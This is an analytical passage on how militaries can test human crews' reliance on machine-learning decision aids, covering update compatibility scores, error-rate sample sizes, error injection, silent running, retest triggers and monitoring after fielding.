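A crew that has learned where an aid goes wrong can lose much of the benefit when the software changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed this with online workers who looked for defective objects with help from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's label or run a calculation that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every label would break even. To make money,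 workers had to learn which labels to doubt, such as those for blue squares.

After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors. But if it introduced errors on objects where they had learned to trust Marvin, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version.

The workers gradually recovered because they saw a result after every object. A targeting crew may wait weeks to learn what it hit, or never find out. But the researchers designed the task so that nobody could become good at it without Marvin, while trained operators can draw on their own expertise, so a bad update may hurt them less. Related experiments with the game found that people learned an aid's failures more easily when these depended on fewer features and occurred consistently, which suggests that crews will struggle to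 learn when an aid fails if its failures are irregular.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, which engineers can calculate without a crew:

C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In six pairs of models trained on data about reoffending, hospital deaths or credit risk, the second model always performed better than the first, but the scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Most military updates would probably score higher, since the second model in each of these pairs had 25 times as much training data as the first.

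An update can cause problems even when its compatibility score is high. Suppose an update raises an aid's accuracy from 90% to 95% and has a compatibility score of 0.95. Suppose also that the crew catches 80% of the wrong labels where it knows the aid tends to make mistakes, but only 20% where it has learned to trust the aid.

| Of 1,000 labels | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in familiar trouble spots | 100 | 5 |
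| Wrong labels in places the crew trusts | 0 | 45 |
| All wrong labels | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong labels the crew misses | 20 | 37 |

After the update, the aid makes half as many mistakes, but the crew fails to catch nearly twice as many as before. The crew may also overrule some of the 95 labels that the update corrected.

Updates to older software can also surprise users, but an engineer who edits one rule can focus the retest on whatever depends on that rule. Retraining a model can change its response to any input. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 also requires testers to consider that training twice on the same data may produce different models. Even without an update, an aid's accuracy can drift if conditions in service come to differ from those in the training data.

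The planned pace of deployment leaves little time to test how operators rely on a model. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). If a trial with crews took two months to arrange and run, its results could describe a version the crews no longer had. The software kept changing even during flight tests of the X-62A.

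### Crews who have to use the aid

Tests are meant to exercise the equipment, so test plans usually have crews use it. In service, operators often have more choice about whether to use it. Soldiers in the Fort Carson trial of armed robotic vehicles did many tasks by hand even after substantial training, and an operator with a planning tool may never open it.

An aid's accuracy in service also depends on when operators choose to use it. Suppose an aid is right on 98% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. A test that requires operators to use it on equal numbers of both will measure 84% accuracy, but it won't show which cases they will use it for in service. An operator who consults it only on hard cases will get correct advice 70% of the time, while one who uses it only on easy cases will get correct advice 98% of the time.

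This obstacle is old, but it probably matters more for advice from machine-learning systems. Staff could do the work of tools like Maven and the DASH planners by familiar methods, whereas a Patriot crew can hardly intercept a missile without Patriot.

Testers should therefore let crews ignore the aid or switch it off in some sessions, and record when they do. The Pentagon's AI office already recommends free play to bring out unscripted behavior, and the same sessions could serve both purposes. Testers would still need sessions in which crews must use the aid, because crews that avoid it give them few decisions to score.

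### Months of experience

A test event lasts days or weeks, but an operator may then use the aid for years. Suppose the aid shows an operator 50 labels a day, and one in 1,000 is wrong. In a two-week test, the operator sees 700 labels and has about an even chance of seeing no errors. Over six months, the operator sees 9,000 labels, of which about nine are wrong.

Those nine errors will improve the operator's judgment only if someone discovers them. If only two are discovered, the aid will seem to make fewer than a quarter of its actual mistakes, and the operator will have good reason to check it less. A visible failure can instead make operators rely on the aid less. In 2003, a Patriot battery that had fired on one false missile ignored fifteen the next day.

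Patriot and Aegis crews had this problem too, but operators of a stable system at least have time to learn from experience. If the aid is updated monthly, an operator with six months' experience may have used six versions of it.

### Fifty-nine errors without a miss

Suppose a military wants 95% confidence that a crew catches at least 95% of an aid's errors. A crew that catches exactly 95% has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n errors in a row. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 59, so the crew has to catch 59 errors without missing one.

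| Aid's error rate | Cases needed to produce 59 errors, on average | Time at one minute per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590 | 10 hours |
| 2% | 2,950 | 49 hours |
| 0.1% | 59,000 | 983 hours |

At a 2% error rate, testers would have to plan for about 3,600 cases to be 95% sure of getting 59 errors, because 2,950 cases would produce that many only on average. They would also have to count the correct labels that the crew overruled.

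The standard is also so strict that a crew with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of passing. Allowing one miss makes the test fairer but raises the requirement to 93 errors, or 4,650 cases.

Testers could spread the work across ten crews, with about six errors each. That would show how well crews do on average, but not whether any one of them is fit for duty.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways. If 40 of the 59 errors involve one kind of camouflage, a perfect score mostly shows that the crew can recognize that camouflage.

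This arithmetic applies to any decision aid, but it is harder to get around when the aid uses machine learning. If engineers understand an aid's rules, they can list its likely faults and test crews on a few examples of each. With a learned aid, nobody has such a list, so testers need a broad sample of faults. They may need a new sample whenever an update changes where the errors occur. If that happened every month, testing an aid with a 2% error rate would take 35,400 cases a year.

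### The case that learned aids differ only in degree

There is a good argument that learned aids are not fundamentally different from complex older software. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish systems more by how many inputs and internal states interact than by whether they were trained. They see no new test problem in an anti-lock brake, which reacts when a simple sensor reading crosses a threshold. By that standard, a small learned model with three inputs could be easier to test than Aegis with all its doctrines.

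Experience with Patriot and Aegis supports much of this argument. Patriot's readable rules did not help the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce the false missile tracks seen in Kuwait. The Navy discovered only in combat that Aegis was not showing operators identification friend or foe (IFF) replies.

In the Tornado case, people could read the system's rules, so the British board could trace the error to overly broad criteria, and an instructor could have warned operators about them in one sentence. If a learned classifier had made the same mistake, investigators might have known only that it had mislabeled the jet. Retraining the classifier on similar jets might have fixed that error and caused others.

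The difference between hand-written rules and a learned system therefore matters little to a crew with seconds to decide. Crews do not read the rules in battle, and the Army had not warned its crews of a weakness its testers knew about. The difference matters much more to a test planner, because readable rules help predict how an aid will behave in untested cases and after a change. The best question to ask about any aid is how well its engineers can make those two predictions. By that measure, Aegis was closer to a learned system than one would expect from its hand-written rules.

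### Injecting errors

Error injection is the most direct way to address the shortage of errors. If testers make 10% of the labels wrong instead of 2%, they need 590 cases rather than 2,950.

The main risk, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, is that crews are more alert in tests than they would be in service. A crew that catches 90% of errors when one label in ten is wrong might catch a much smaller share when one in fifty is wrong.

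Testers can check for this by giving similar crews aids with different error rates, such as 10%, 5% and 2%. If crews catch about the same share of errors at each rate, the test at 10% is probably good enough. If they catch a smaller share as errors become rarer, the result at 10% overstates how well they catch rare errors, and testers will have to run long sessions with few errors.

Realistic errors are also harder to choose for a learned aid. Testers can imitate the *Gettysburg*'s fault by withholding IFF replies, but an error they invent for a trained image classifier may look nothing like the model's own, and crews may spot it too easily. Testers can avoid this by replaying the model's real mistakes.

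Automated searches can find such mistakes quickly by using the result of each trial to choose the next, but the Department of Defense's guidebook notes that the available tools need an approved simulation to work in. These searches look for the worst cases, so a crew's score on those cases won't predict how many ordinary errors it would catch.

### Silent running beside human crews

In silent running, the aid processes real data while a crew does the job without seeing the aid's output. Engineers then compare the aid's decisions with the crew's. Some self-driving car developers do something similar by recording data when the software and the human driver disagree, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

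Running an aid while hiding its advice from the crew can produce thousands of realistic cases without the risk that the crew will act on bad advice. Suppose a crew labels 10,000 tracks as friendly or hostile and gets 90% right, the aid gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 1,400 tracks, so analysts can investigate those instead of all 10,000. The aid will be right on 950 of them and the crew on 450. Analysts would miss the 50 tracks that both got wrong, and there would be more of these if the crew and the aid tended to make mistakes on the same tracks.

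Silent running does not directly measure reliance, because the crew never sees the aid's advice. But the 450 tracks that only the crew got right are well suited to error injection. Testers could show them to similar crews, some with the aid's wrong labels and some with no labels. If the crews with labels made more mistakes, the wrong labels misled them.

The same method could prepare crews for an update. Engineers could run the new version without displaying its labels while crews kept using the old one, then show crews the cases the two versions labeled differently. In the earlier example, with a compatibility score of 0.95, the versions would disagree on 140 of the 1,000 labels. That is too many to cover in a briefing, but enough to reveal any pattern in which cases each version got wrong.

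### Retest triggers

The Pentagon already requires some preparation for retesting. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires a program's test strategy to include a plan for spotting changes in the design or environment that may call for more tests. Test organizations must also help detect data drift and support the ability to return to an earlier version.

A compatibility score would make a good trigger for new trials with crews, because engineers could calculate it overnight. A program could require a trial whenever an update got more than, say, 1% of the previously correct cases wrong. A trigger based on overall accuracy would not require one for the update in the example above, even though that update nearly doubled the mistakes that the crew missed.

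Returning to an earlier version of a decision aid is a useful emergency measure, but operators who have adapted to the new version will have to remember where the old one went wrong.

Engineers can also reduce the need for retests by penalizing new errors during retraining. Bansal and colleagues did this by adding a term to the usual training objective:

L꜀ = L + λD

L is the ordinary penalty for poor predictions, D is an extra penalty for poor predictions on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of D. Raising λ could often make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Requiring very high compatibility could make the model noticeably less accurate, which might not be worthwhile if the enemy had changed tactics.

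The strongest objection to retest triggers is that too few people may be available to act on them. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programs on a fast-track acquisition route in February 2026. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions, GAO finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. The services have their own testers, but these figures give little reason to expect an independent check of every retest.

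### Limits on where crews may use the aid

Commanders can restrict a learned aid to conditions that testers have covered, such as daylight images of desert taken from a certain height. This leaves fewer combinations of conditions to test and gives operators a simple rule that is easy to learn.

Limiting an aid to certain conditions works less well if the aid fails unpredictably within them, as learned models can. The limits may also exclude the conditions in which a crew most needs help. An enemy who learns that the crew can't use the aid at night, for example, could choose to attack then.

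Limits on an aid's use can weaken during a war, as the Army's early instruction not to use Patriot's automatic mode did in 1991. Testers should also try the aid somewhat beyond its limits, so commanders know what they risk by lifting them.

### Monitoring after fielding

The National Academies committee was certain that fielded models would encounter conditions missing from their training data. No test before fielding can remove that problem or reproduce months of use, so some monitoring after fielding is unavoidable, and it needs to cover operators as well as software.

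Models are hardest to monitor where fighting is most likely, because commercial systems for monitoring and retraining them often assume a constant, fast data connection, which many forward-deployed units will not have. Recorders on site could store the data until a unit returned, but a warning that arrived months later would not help the crew that needed it. The committee suggested doing some of the retraining and retesting in the field. This would shorten the delay, but units might end up with different versions of the same aid, and an operator who changed units would have to relearn where it fails.
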